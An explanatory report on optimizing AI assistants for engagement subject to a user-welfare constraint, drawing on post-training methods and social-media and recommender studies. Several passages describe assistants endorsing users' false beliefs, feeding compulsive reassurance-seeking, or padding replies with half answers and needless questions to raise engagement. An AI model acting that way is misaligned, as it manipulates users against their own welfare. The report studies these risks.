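# Optimizing AI assistants for engagement under a user-welfare constraint

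## What would it mean to optimize an assistant for engagement under a welfare constraint?

A company that makes an AI assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini starts with a language model, a program that writes text. The company chooses what counts as a good reply and trains the model to give such replies more often. It could count a reply as good if it keeps people using the product. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which draws on a workshop with staff of seven platforms, reports that most large social media platforms rank posts and videos mainly on that principle. Yet many users seem to regret the time they spend on such platforms, and *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) starts from this observation. Optimizing an assistant for engagement under a welfare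 constraint would be a compromise in which the company trains it so that people use it as much as possible, on condition that they do not end up worse off.

### Why companies want engagement

Use of an assistant brings in money in several ways. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, earns revenue from advertising, subscriptions, business contracts and pay-per-use access for developers. Its advertising business reached $1 billion in annualized revenue less than 200 days after launch, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). Advertisements earn money only when people see them, and subscribers who stop using the app will probably soon stop paying. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) relayed that ChatGPT had missed its target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025 and that losing subscribers remained a challenge. By October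 2026, ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026).

Competition adds to the pressure. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), describes an urgent message that the head of ChatGPT sent to all employees in October 2025. The message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

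How a company makes money affects which kind of use it cares about. Under advertising or pay-per-use pricing, an extra message can bring in revenue. Under a flat monthly fee, an extra message adds computing costs, and revenue comes from renewals. In *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI says it doesn't measure success by time spent but does watch whether people return, which fits subscription pricing better.

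### How post-training works

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) divides chatbot training into two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. In post-training, it learns to give good responses, partly by imitating examples and partly by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a score.

In each round of reinforcement learning, the model receives a prompt and produces one or more responses, a scorer rates them, and the training program adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. For questions without a checkable answer, the scorer is usually a reward model, a second model trained to predict how good a response is. The reward model learns from pairs of responses in which a person has marked the better one. Its training raises the preferred response's score relative to the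 other's.

The standard objective, which Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, and Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, give in slightly different notation, is:

maximize E[ r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) ]

Here x is a prompt from the training set and y is a response to it. The policy π is the model, treated as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. The reward r(x, y) is the response's score, and E is the average over prompts and over the responses that π produces. The reference policy π₀ is usually the model just before reinforcement learning. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new policy has moved from the old one on a given prompt. It is zero when the two assign the same probabilities, and it grows as the new policy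 gives more probability to responses that the old one rarely gave. The number β sets the strength of the penalty for that movement. Clay and colleagues explain that without the penalty, a model tends to lose its fluency and to produce responses that score highly without being good.

This formula does not define "good." The reward can come from a checker of mathematical answers, from human raters, or from a prediction of what the user will do next. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained chat characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger with the stated goal of raising engagement. Meta built a model that estimates the probability that a user will continue the conversation within ten minutes of a reply, and used it to select training examples. The reward in reinforcement learning came from a separate model, based on trained annotators' judgments of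 which replies were more engaging.

A company can also optimize for engagement after training, when it chooses which version to release. Nie and colleagues tested each new version on randomly chosen users for a week and compared their activity with that of a control group. If a company trains for helpfulness but releases whichever version brings people back most often, it is still selecting for engagement. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four things people may mean when they say a platform "maximizes" a metric: the company's overall goal, a team's goal over six to twelve months, the test for launching a feature, or a term in the formula that ranks content. A welfare constraint could apply at any of these levels, but a constraint in training would do little good if the launch decision ignored it.

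### Engagement, preference and welfare

Suppose a man asks an assistant every night whether his girlfriend's short text messages mean she is losing interest. Each time, the assistant tells him she is probably just busy, and he feels better and goes to sleep. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) use a similar case in *Position*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML. They see nothing wrong with the comforting answer if it is given once. Repeated for weeks, it can delay an honest look at the relationship, and scoring each reply separately would not detect the delay.

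Engagement is how much people use a product, measured by behavior such as return visits, messages sent or time spent. Retention, one kind of engagement, is the share of users who come back after a given period. Platform engineers often use "engagement" more narrowly, for an action on a single item, such as a click or like. Nie and colleagues measure breadth and depth. Breadth is the share of periods in the test window in which a user was active, averaged over all users. Depth is the average amount of activity among those who were active at all. The man with the nightly question would raise breadth every time he came back, and longer conversations would add more to depth.

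His choices and clicks are taken to show that he wants more reassurance, which is his revealed preference. If asked, he may say he wants to stop asking for reassurance and talk to her, which is his stated preference. Kleinberg and colleagues illustrate the gap with a party guest who has emptied a bowl of potato chips. A well-meaning host may conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, which makes things worse because the guest is hoping somebody will take it away. An empty salad bowl would look the same, but refilling it would have been fine.

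People do report this kind of conflict with chatbots. *Reassurance Robots* (2026) collects online posts by people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, for whom seeking reassurance can itself be a compulsion. Some of them use the clinical term for their behavior, write that they want to stop, and ask other posters how. The collection has only a little over 25 posts on compulsions involving AI, and people who post about a problem are hardly typical users. In a much larger study, *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, and describe a similar conflict in a cluster of users who kept returning compulsively after saying that they meant to act on their own.

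Regret is a person's later judgment that they would rather not have spent the time or followed the advice. Sharma and colleagues found that some users sent partners or relatives messages the assistant had drafted, then wrote things like "it wasn't me". Regret is useful evidence, but it misses some harm. In the same study, most users who had adopted and acted on false beliefs that the assistant endorsed continued to believe them.

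User welfare, the broadest of these terms, is how well a person's life goes as a result of using the product. Anderson and colleagues similarly define well-being as support for a person's functioning and life outcomes over the longer run, and they warn against equating it with feeling good, since hard exercise can hurt and still be worth it. By this standard, the nightly conversations might be bad for the man, or they might be helping him through an anxious month, and the log of his visits would be the same in either case.

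Such conversations are a small part of what assistants do. Chatterji and colleagues estimate that relationships and personal reflection account for 1.9% of ChatGPT messages. With about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, that is still about 50 million a day.

### The constrained objective

Write G(π) for expected engagement when the assistant follows policy π, and W(π) for expected user welfare, each averaged over users. The objective in question is then:

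maximize G(π) subject to W(π) ≥ τ

The threshold τ is the lowest level of welfare that the constraint allows. Choosing it means deciding whether "worse off" is relative to life without the assistant, with the previous version, or with a competitor's product. If the comparison is to life without the assistant, one can score welfare as the difference the assistant makes and set τ to zero. Training can keep the penalty for moving away from the reference policy and enforce the constraint with a weight on welfare that rises whenever measured welfare falls below τ.

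Suppose a company has three versions of its assistant, which differ in how they handle questions like the nightly one. The numbers are invented, and zero welfare means the user is no better or worse off than without the product.

| Version | Visits per week | Welfare | Visits + 0.5 × welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: reassures every time and invites another question | 7 | −1 | 6.5 |
| B: reassures, and sometimes asks whether he has talked to her | 6 | +0.5 | 6.25 |
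| C: urges him to talk to her and log off | 3 | +2 | 4 |

Maximizing engagement alone selects A. The constrained objective, with τ at zero, selects B.

Maximizing welfare alone would select C. Under the constraint, welfare above the threshold does not affect the choice, so the company gives up C's extra benefit to users for three more visits a week. In a simulation in *Machine Love* (2023), environments tuned for engagement produced an average flourishing score of 2.38 among the simulated inhabitants, compared with 3.40 for environments tuned for flourishing. A threshold of 3 would exclude the typical result of tuning for engagement but still permit designs that score well below what was achievable.

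Another rule is to multiply welfare by a fixed weight and add it to engagement. With a weight of 0.5, this rule selects A, which leaves the average user worse off, because the extra visit outweighs the loss in welfare. With any finite weight, a large enough gain in engagement can outweigh harm to users. *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (2026) contains an objective of this type. It models an AI service that decides for each query whether to show an answer with or without an advertisement, and its social-welfare version adds the user's benefit to the company's payoff with equal weight. In the table, a weight of 1 would select B, as the constraint does, but the company would have to know in advance that 1 was the right weight.

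A company can run a strict safety filter alongside an engagement objective and still have no welfare constraint. Meta's system automatically rejects unsafe prompts and replies, and each new model must pass automated evaluation and adversarial testing before release. These checks target forbidden content. "She is probably just busy" breaks no rule on the first night or the fortieth, and all three versions in the table could pass. The reward that Nie and colleagues describe also has no term for how users' lives go.

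The nearest published proposal comes from Anderson and colleagues, who call for "multi-objective, constrained post-training". They would train toward several targets, including helpfulness, truthfulness and the user's agency, and set explicit limits on failures such as unjustified agreement and manipulation. Engagement is not one of their targets. They also propose this training for at least one opt-in mode, whereas a company that maximized engagement under a constraint would presumably do so in its main product.

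### What would make the objective coherent

For the objective to be technically coherent, four things have to be true of it.

Engagement and welfare both need definitions precise enough to compute. Engagement already has them, such as the formulas for breadth and depth. Defining welfare requires decisions that log data can't settle, such as which questions to ask, how many weeks to wait before asking them, and whether harm to the girlfriend counts.

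The problem has a solution only if at least one policy satisfies the constraint. If τ is set at users' welfare without the product, this requirement is almost trivial to meet in theory, because an assistant that nobody uses leaves their welfare unchanged. It is harder to meet if τ is higher, or if the company also insists on a product that people want and a policy close to the reference model.

Training must be able to find a good policy among those that satisfy the welfare constraint. Reinforcement learning usually scores single replies, but effects on welfare appear over weeks. Clay and colleagues note that a multi-turn conversation can easily involve more than 10,000 successive choices of words or word pieces, compared with 250 to 3,000 moves in well-known game-playing systems. Nie and colleagues avoided this problem by holding the conversation fixed and optimizing only the last reply.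 Success also depends on how likely the model is to produce the desired behavior before training. When Clay and colleagues rewarded models only for producing one particular sentence, a model that began with a probability of about 3.5% eventually learned it, while one that began at about 0.5% never did. If the reference model almost never questions a user's framing, rewarding it only when it does may happen too rarely to teach the habit, although partial credit for steps toward that behavior can help.

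Finally, meeting the measured constraint must protect users' actual welfare. Training uses a stand-in for welfare, such as a survey, scale, label or model score, and the pressure to raise engagement favors any policy that scores well on that measure, whether or not users are well. If the measure were a satisfaction rating at the end of each chat, the man with the nightly question would give a high rating every night.

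## Do people engage with what they say they want?

A welfare constraint matters more the further engagement and user welfare diverge. If people used a product more only when it did them more good, a company could maximize engagement without the constraint. Most of the evidence comes from social media, where platforms have ranked feeds by predicted engagement for years and researchers have asked users what they think of the result.

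### Two selves in one user

Kleinberg and colleagues turn their story of the party guest and the potato chips into a mathematical model. A user with an impulsive self and a reflective self scrolls through a feed one item at a time. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user goes on to the next one without thinking. If not, the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, knowing that the impulsive self may keep the user there too long.

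Four numbers describe a session. The moreishness p is the probability that an item appeals to the impulsive self. The value v is what an average item is worth to the reflective self while that self is still interested. The span q is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self is still interested. W is what the user could have gained by spending the time on something else.

A session has two phases. In the first, the user is still getting something out of the feed. This phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each item brings a net gain of v − W. Then the reflective self is done and would like to leave, but it can't until an item fails to appeal to the impulsive self. This second phase lasts p/(1 − p) items on average, and each of them costs the user W. Adding the phases gives:

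expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the net value would be negative, the reflective self never opens the app, and both quantities are zero. The table shows the formulas' results for invented numbers, with W set to 1.

| Content | p | q | v | Items per session | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.5 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
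| Stays interesting for longer | 0 | 0.75 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| More moreish | 2/3 | 0.5 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Takes longer to deliver less | 0 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 4 | 2 |

All three changes double the length of the session. The first also doubles the user's benefit, and the other two halve that benefit. A platform that sees only session lengths can't tell these cases apart, even if it wants its users to be happy, as the model's platform does. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever the most engaging content is worse for the user than the best available content, it either is more moreish or has a longer span and a lower value. Their example of the latter is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough.

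Suppose the platform keeps raising moreishness from the starting point. At p = 0.8, sessions average six items and the net value to the user is zero. Beyond that, the user quits altogether. Engagement would climb steadily and then collapse, which is how the model accounts for heavy users who suddenly delete their accounts. But if value rises with moreishness, some increase can help the user before further increases start to hurt. In that case too, the content that maximizes engagement leaves the user with a net value of zero.

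In this model, users who expect the product to leave them worse off don't use it. A platform that maximizes engagement therefore already satisfies a welfare constraint with the threshold τ set at users' welfare without the product, and only a higher threshold would protect anyone. But this result depends on users correctly predicting their own sessions. Someone who underestimates how long they will stay can keep opening an app that leaves them worse off.

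In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, engagement is a good guide to welfare when no content is very moreish and all content has roughly equal value. They suggest ways for a platform to check whether these conditions hold. It can ask people how they feel about a session afterwards and see whether longer sessions get better or worse ratings. It can count visitors as well as minutes, since longer sessions among fewer visitors suggest moreish content. It can also interrupt the feed with a suggested break. If people leave at that point, they were probably staying on impulse.

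The model leaves out items that respond to the user and habits that build up from one session to the next. It also assumes, rather than shows, that the reflective self's preferences are the user's real ones.

### What users say about their feeds

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll et al., 2025) compared the tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm picked for 806 users with what those users said they wanted. In February 2023, a browser extension saved the first ten tweets the algorithm had picked for each person. The researchers also retrieved the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed, as a chronological feed would have shown. Participants saw all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. The researchers preregistered their hypotheses and analysis.

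Participants rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher overall than those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. The algorithm's political tweets were much angrier, by 0.75 standard deviations, and across all political tweets its selection made readers feel worse about the other side. Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm makes people spend more time on the site than a chronological feed does. The extra time therefore came with almost no gain in how much people said they wanted the tweets they saw.

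Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed ranked by stated preference. From the roughly twenty tweets each person had rated, they kept the ten that the person most wanted to see. The new feed had less anger, partisanship and hostility between political camps. However, nearly all of the improvement came from removing tweets by the reader's opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. The pool of twenty tweets was small, and half of it was chosen for engagement, so people might welcome civil posts from opponents if more were available. When the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets by favoring those that didn't express hostility, the feed became less hostile without becoming more one-sided.

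*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) studied the same platform after it became X, but looked at values instead of individual posts. The researchers recruited 715 American users in September and October 2024, asked them about 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and concern for nature, and used a language model to label the values expressed in posts from their feeds. They then compared each person's ranking of the values with the values in posts from followed accounts, and with the values that made a post more likely to reach the algorithmic "For You" feed. People tended to follow accounts that fit their values, but the algorithm tended to promote posts that fit them less well. The average correlation was 0.30 for followed accounts and −0.15 for the values the algorithm promoted, on a scale from −1 to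 1.

The mismatch was larger for Democrats (a correlation of −0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04). In a replication, the correlation was again negative for Democrats but very slightly positive for Republicans.

The posts that people liked or reposted matched their values fairly well, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41, but for replies the correlation was close to zero, and slightly negative among Democrats. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), a summary from the university, describes users as more likely to engage with content they disagree with, but the figures for likes and reposts suggest the opposite. Replies made up only 6.8% of engagement events. They could still have a large effect, because code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suggest a feedback loop in which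 people argue with posts they dislike and the algorithm then shows them more such posts. They have not tested this loop causally, and their data on individual engagement come from only 149 people.

X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, has largely accepted this explanation. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) quotes him as saying that the company knew angry replies were bringing people more of the same content. According to Bier, X then gave predicted replies 15 times more weight when the post came from a friend, and this cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. If he is right, a platform can narrow the gap between what people engage with and what they say they want by changing how it weights their behavior, without asking them what they want.

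When participants in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) configured feeds around their own values, the resulting order had no correlation with that of their engagement-based feeds. *Alexandria* (2025) also let people re-rank their feeds, and they often asked for more informativeness and usefulness, among other qualities.

For *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) interviewed 20 Americans aged 18 to 24. The participants said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from sources that NewsGuard, a service that rates news outlets, considers unreliable. They blamed the algorithm for putting engagement ahead of quality. When asked to design a news feed for a fictional person, they chose better sources than those in a feed that maximized engagement, and they found their own feeds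 more satisfying. They also included posts the person would find entertaining or relevant.

The study can't show how common the gap is, because the researchers interviewed only people who had one. Still, they turned away just 4 of the 38 otherwise eligible people for not showing a gap.

*Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues, 2023) reports a much larger experiment comparing algorithms that target actual preferences with algorithms that target ideal ones. The researchers first asked 898 people how much they actually wanted to read each of 52 news articles and how much they would ideally want to, then trained models to predict both answers. Next, they recruited 6,488 new participants and recommended each an article selected by predicted actual preference, by predicted ideal preference, or at random. Everyone had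 to read the recommended article, whether or not they had chosen it, so that the ratings wouldn't come only from people who had wanted to read it.

The table gives the results for the 2,504 people for whom the two models recommended different articles. All rows except the first and last show answers on a seven-point scale.

| Outcome | Actual preference | Ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
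| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off after reading | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |
| Would pay per month (free response) | 1.84 | 2.19 |

The ideal-preference system got fewer clicks but scored slightly higher on people's stated intention to come back. Nobody tracked whether they actually did. A company optimizing for clicks might therefore choose a different system than one optimizing for retention, even with the same data. Platforms have since gathered their own evidence on this by adding survey answers to their rankings.

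### Regret and self-control

People can say in a survey what they would ideally read without having to act on it. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) describes an experiment in which people could act on their wish to use their phones less. In 2020, the researchers recruited about 2,000 American adults and installed an app that measured time spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

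The researchers paid one group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments stopped, this group was still using the apps 12 minutes a day less than the control group, which suggests that part of ordinary use is habit. Another group received a tool for setting daily limits on each app, which took effect the next day. Nobody had to use it, but 89% did, and their use fell by 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks. On average, people were willing to pay $4.20 to keep the tool for three more weeks.

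Allcott and colleagues combine these results with an economic model to estimate that self-control problems, made worse by habit, account for 31% of social media use, or 48 minutes a day. Self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. The estimate is for people who answered a Facebook advertisement in the first year of the pandemic, before short videos made up much of social media. The researchers also guided participants through setting their limits, and the tool would probably have had less effect without that help.

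The original paper on the experiment, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song's *Digital Addiction* (2021), also found evidence that people are partly unaware of their self-control problems and pay too little attention to how habits form. This weakens the two-selves model's reassuring result that users who would end up worse off stay away. Some people will misjudge what a product does to them and keep coming back, so even a constraint that only requires users to be as well off as they would be without the product could protect them.

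Using social media less improved well-being only modestly, by 0.09 standard deviations in the paid group, mainly because people could concentrate better. Neither treatment significantly affected happiness, life satisfaction, depression or anxiety. Allcott and colleagues estimate that overuse in the United States costs about $20 billion a year. They also cite estimates that a single platform gives its American users between $50 billion and more than $300 billion of value a year. By these figures, the average user is better off with social media, despite using it too much. An assistant with a similar balance would satisfy an average-welfare constraint with τ at zero without removing the 48 unwanted minutes.

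*Before You Scroll Again* (2026) measured regret about individual sessions of social media use. Regret correlated weakly with session length (0.20) and more strongly with the gap between how long people had meant to stay and how long they felt they had stayed (0.48). This pattern fits the two-selves model, in which a long session does no harm if the reflective self wanted it.

Regret also depends on what people do in a session. *What Social Media Use Do People Regret?* (2024) analyzed 34,000 smartphone screenshots and found that people regretted viewing recommended content and comment threads most, and regretted searching and communicating with other people less.

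### In defense of revealed preference

Economists have traditionally trusted what people choose over what they say. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that survey answers may fail to predict behavior, and that people may give the answer they think the researcher wants to hear. Few people, for example, would say in a survey that they want more celebrity gossip. Kim and colleagues asked participants to design a feed for a fictional person partly to reduce this bias, but people may well choose more worthwhile material for somebody else than they would want for themselves.

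There are also substantive reasons to optimize for clicks. People in the Khambatta experiment enjoyed the articles they "actually" wanted more than the ones they "ideally" wanted, and enjoyment is part of a good life. Twitter users preferred the algorithm's picks overall to a feed with no ranking, though that is a weak baseline. Giving people what they say they want can also harm others, as the one-sided political feeds in the Twitter audit suggest. Epstein told 404 Media that feeds built around users' values could become "value echo chambers".

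Defenders of revealed preference will find the evidence on self-control harder to dismiss, because it concerns behavior. People who set limits on their apps and would pay to keep them are also making choices, which conflict with what they choose once the app is open. Following an account is a choice too, and on X, people's choices of whom to follow matched their values much better than the ranked feed did. Much of the conflict is therefore between what people choose ahead of time and what they choose in the moment, and only part of it is between what they say and what they do.

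When people want one thing on reflection but choose another in the moment, behavior alone can't establish which is better for them. Favoring the reflective preference seems right for someone who would pay to have Instagram locked, but less obviously right for someone who says he ought to read more about monetary policy but never does when given the chance. A company that doesn't want to settle the question can at least give more weight to more deliberate behavior, such as renewing a subscription or setting a limit.

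### From feeds to assistants

None of these studies involved an assistant, so applying them to one takes some inference. The theory's case of content that takes more time but provides less value carries over most directly, because people often come to an assistant to get something done. If training rewarded the number of messages, the model could learn to give half an answer and offer the rest, or to ask a clarifying question it didn't need. The logged conversation would be longer, but the user would have lost time without being tempted by anything.

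Message counts, like replies on X, can also rise when people are dissatisfied. Someone who argues with an assistant, or has to correct the same mistake three times, sends more messages than someone who gets a good answer at once.

Retention seems to be a better measure of welfare than time spent scrolling, because in the two-selves model the reflective self decides whether to open the app. A company that wanted people to come back tomorrow would also have a reason to finish their tasks quickly today. But opening an app isn't always a considered decision. More than 70% of the participants in the Allcott experiment said they often or always checked their phone immediately upon waking. Retention may also be high when the visits don't help the user, as with the man who asks every night whether his girlfriend is losing interest.

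Moreishness probably works differently in a chat. Kleinberg and colleagues extend their model to platforms where the user has to pick the next item. Having to choose interrupts impulsive use, although a tempting thumbnail can restart it. An assistant normally waits for the user to type something, which gives the user a chance to reflect that an autoplaying feed does not. A suggested follow-up question at the end of a reply may act like the thumbnail. The findings on regret are also somewhat encouraging about everyday use, since looking something up with an assistant is a lot like searching. They are less informative about long personal conversations, for which surveys of chatbot users are more direct evidence.

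In other respects, an assistant gives the optimizer more freedom than a feed does. A feed can only choose among existing posts, whereas a language model writes each reply for the person reading it. Kleinberg and colleagues compare a platform with a vast supply of content to a party host who could bioengineer chips to maximize how many the guest eats. The comparison fits a language model even better. In their model, engagement was a safe guide only if none of the content was very moreish. A feed of science lectures might meet that condition, but a language model has no fixed stock of content, so it could learn in training to write new, moreish replies.

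The findings about political hostility apply less well to assistants, because they depend on a supply of angry posts by other people. Outside researchers would also find it harder to audit an assistant than Twitter, where the chronological feed showed what people would have seen without the algorithm. An assistant has no unranked reply to compare with. The nearest substitute may be the model before reinforcement learning, which the public usually can't use.

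Finally, an assistant receives far more stated preferences than a feed does, because users tell it what they want in nearly every message. This helps with tasks, since someone who asks for a two-line summary has said what would count as a good reply. But a request can come from either self. When the man asks about his girlfriend's text messages, his words and behavior both suggest that he wants more reassurance. He would reveal his wish to stop asking only if he happened to mention it or if someone asked him the next morning.

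## What happened when platforms added satisfaction to engagement?

Clicks don't show whether people are glad they clicked, so platforms began asking them and using their answers to help rank posts and videos. Companies have tried this with hundreds of millions of users, which makes recommender systems the best available test of combining engagement with a measure closer to user welfare.

### How a feed ranks items

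Moehring, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Better Feeds*, a report for the Knight-Georgetown Institute, describe the usual process. The platform removes items that break its rules, picks plausible candidates from what may be billions of items, gives each candidate a score, and then adjusts the order to avoid repetition. In the traditional design, the score is a weighted sum:

score = w₁ · P(click) + w₂ · P(like) + w₃ · P(comment) + …

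Each P is a model's estimate of the probability that this user will take that action on this item, and each w is a weight the company sets. To account for satisfaction, the company can add a term, such as the predicted probability that the user would call the item worth their time. According to Cunningham and colleagues, a full ranking formula often has hundreds of further terms and adjustments, and platforms don't agree on how to find the weights that maximize long-term retention.

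Some of these terms are quality scores, which rate an item regardless of who sees it. Staff at many platforms have found that quality tends to be lower when predicted engagement is higher. An internal Facebook analysis found that posts with very high reach, especially the top 1–2%, were more likely than the average post to strike users as "bad for the world".

Survey answers are harder to use because very few of the items shown to users have one. Platforms train a model on the answers they have to predict the missing ones, which is called imputation. Five of the seven platforms at Cunningham and colleagues' workshop already used surveys about individual items. One of them put the typical correlation between predicted and actual answers at about 0.2, so the predictions account for only about 4% of the variation. Such a model can improve the average item across millions of feeds, but it is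 a poor guide to what a particular person thinks of a particular video.

Survey results also depend on how the question is worded. "Worth your time" is a low standard, and on five-point scales most people choose 4 or 5. YouTube once used a scale that ran from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding", with three grades of "good" in between. Former Facebook employees have said that the company chose the question "Is this post good for the world?" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation. A company can influence the results by choosing the question, and this would also be true of a welfare constraint based on a survey.

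Even so, these signals can change what people see. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predictions of people's "worth your time" answers to its ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. It also trained a model to predict when people would click the X that hides a post. Using those predictions in ranking raised "worth your time" ratings by 3.3% and cut viral inflammatory content by 8–10%.

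### Filling in the missing answers

The most detailed public account of imputation is *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction* (Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), by a team mostly at Google. It describes a large commercial recommender trained by reinforcement learning, with engagement as the reward. A survey asked users to rate an item in their recent history from one to five. About 2% responded, so only one in thousands of engagement signals came with a rating.

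The ratings added information to the behavioral data. In more than two million rated interactions, people who finished more of an item tended to rate it higher, but people who finished the same share often gave very different ratings.

The researchers added a second output to the recommender's neural network, which predicted the probability that a user would rate an item 4 or 5. Survey answers adjusted only this output, not the rest of the network. Most ratings were high, so a model could have done well by predicting that everyone was satisfied. To prevent this, the researchers gave low ratings extra weight in training, then corrected the predictions to match the true share of satisfied users.

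In one of their tests, a model given only the user's history and context predicted ratings as well as a model given only information about the rated item. The network therefore probably learned, in part, which users give high ratings, and that doesn't help to choose between two videos for the same person.

The new reward combined engagement with the predicted probability of satisfaction, s:

reward = engagement × s if s is above 0.75, and 0 otherwise

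The table shows its effect on three videos, with invented numbers and with minutes watched as the measure of engagement.

| Video | Minutes watched | s | Minutes × s | Reward with cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.70 | 7.0 | 0 |
| B | 8 | 0.80 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| C | 5 | 0.95 | 4.75 | 4.75 |

A has the highest reward under engagement alone and under simple multiplication. With the cut-off, B does, although C would satisfy the user most. The cut-off works like a welfare threshold for each item, since no amount of watching can make up for a score below it, but above it the choice still depends mostly on engagement. Unlike a true constraint, it doesn't guarantee any level of satisfaction, because the recommender gets no reward for showing A but can still show it. In live tests, simple multiplication reduced unsatisfying engagement without significantly increasing satisfying engagement,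 and the cut-off worked considerably better.

The main experiment ran for over a month. Satisfied engagement rose by 0.23% and unsatisfying engagement fell by 0.93%. These effects are small, but the researchers changed only one part of the system, a candidate generator whose output a separate model then ranked.

Because they had so few survey answers, Christakopoulou and colleagues measured success mainly with a second model that also predicts satisfaction. Its design and inputs differed from the first model's, but if the people who answer surveys are unusual, both models could be wrong in the same way. Direct evidence also suggested that satisfaction improved. Five-star ratings rose by 0.48%, one- and two-star ratings fell by 1.89%, and users dismissed 3.03% fewer items, even though dismissals weren't used to train the satisfaction model. The researchers don't report the effect on total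 engagement or retention, so the experiment doesn't show whether either fell as satisfaction rose.

Li, He and colleagues (2026) at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, report results for both satisfaction and engagement in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*. Kuaishou showed a one-tap question, "Are you satisfied with this video?", on about 0.5% of views. Fewer than 2% of viewers responded, which leaves at most one answer per 10,000 views. The company trained its ranking model on these answers alongside viewers' behavior and tested it for seven days in two settings. Satisfied answers rose by 0.93% and 0.53%, watch time by 0.56% and 0.46%, and a seven-day retention measure by 0.04% in both. At this scale and over one week, there was no trade-off between satisfaction and engagement.

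However, the question appeared only after seven seconds or half the video, so people who swiped away at once never saw it. Li and colleagues also deliberately asked about the immediate experience of one video. Someone could be satisfied with each of 200 videos and still regret spending the evening watching them. To validate the survey, the researchers showed that satisfied viewers also watched and interacted more than usual. That is good evidence that people answered sincerely, but it can't show that the survey detects harm that behavioral data doesn't.

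*From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (2026) applies the same method to AI-written text. It combines search users' interaction logs with their explicit satisfaction scores to predict how satisfied people are with AI-generated overviews.

### A constrained recommender in production

Kuaishou had earlier tried a method closer to the constrained objective. Cai, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Two-Stage Constrained Actor-Critic for Short Video Recommendation*, state the company's problem as:

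maximize expected watch time, subject to expected interactions of type i ≥ Cᵢ, for every i

The interactions include likes, shares and comments, and each Cᵢ is the lowest acceptable amount. This has the same form as maximizing engagement G subject to welfare W ≥ τ, but with several constraints.

A standard method adds each constrained signal to the reward, weighted by a Lagrange multiplier. Cai and colleagues found that this worked poorly for them. Every view produces some watch time, but a user may watch dozens of videos without sharing one, so watch time dominated the other signals. Finding a good multiplier for each interaction would also have taken many slow training runs.

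Their alternative begins by training a separate policy for each interaction, which pursues that interaction and ignores watch time. They then train the main policy to maximize watch time while staying close to these interaction policies, as measured by KL divergence. In theory, the best main policy is:

π*(a) ∝ ∏ᵢ πᵢ(a)^(λᵢ/Λ) · exp(A(a)/Λ)

Here a is a video, πᵢ(a) is the probability that interaction policy i would recommend it, and A(a) is how much more watch time than usual the video should bring. The multipliers λᵢ set the strength of each constraint, and Λ is their sum. The product is a kind of average of the interaction policies, and the last factor shifts it toward videos expected to bring more watch time. This shift is slight when Λ is large and grows as Λ shrinks, until watch time dominates.

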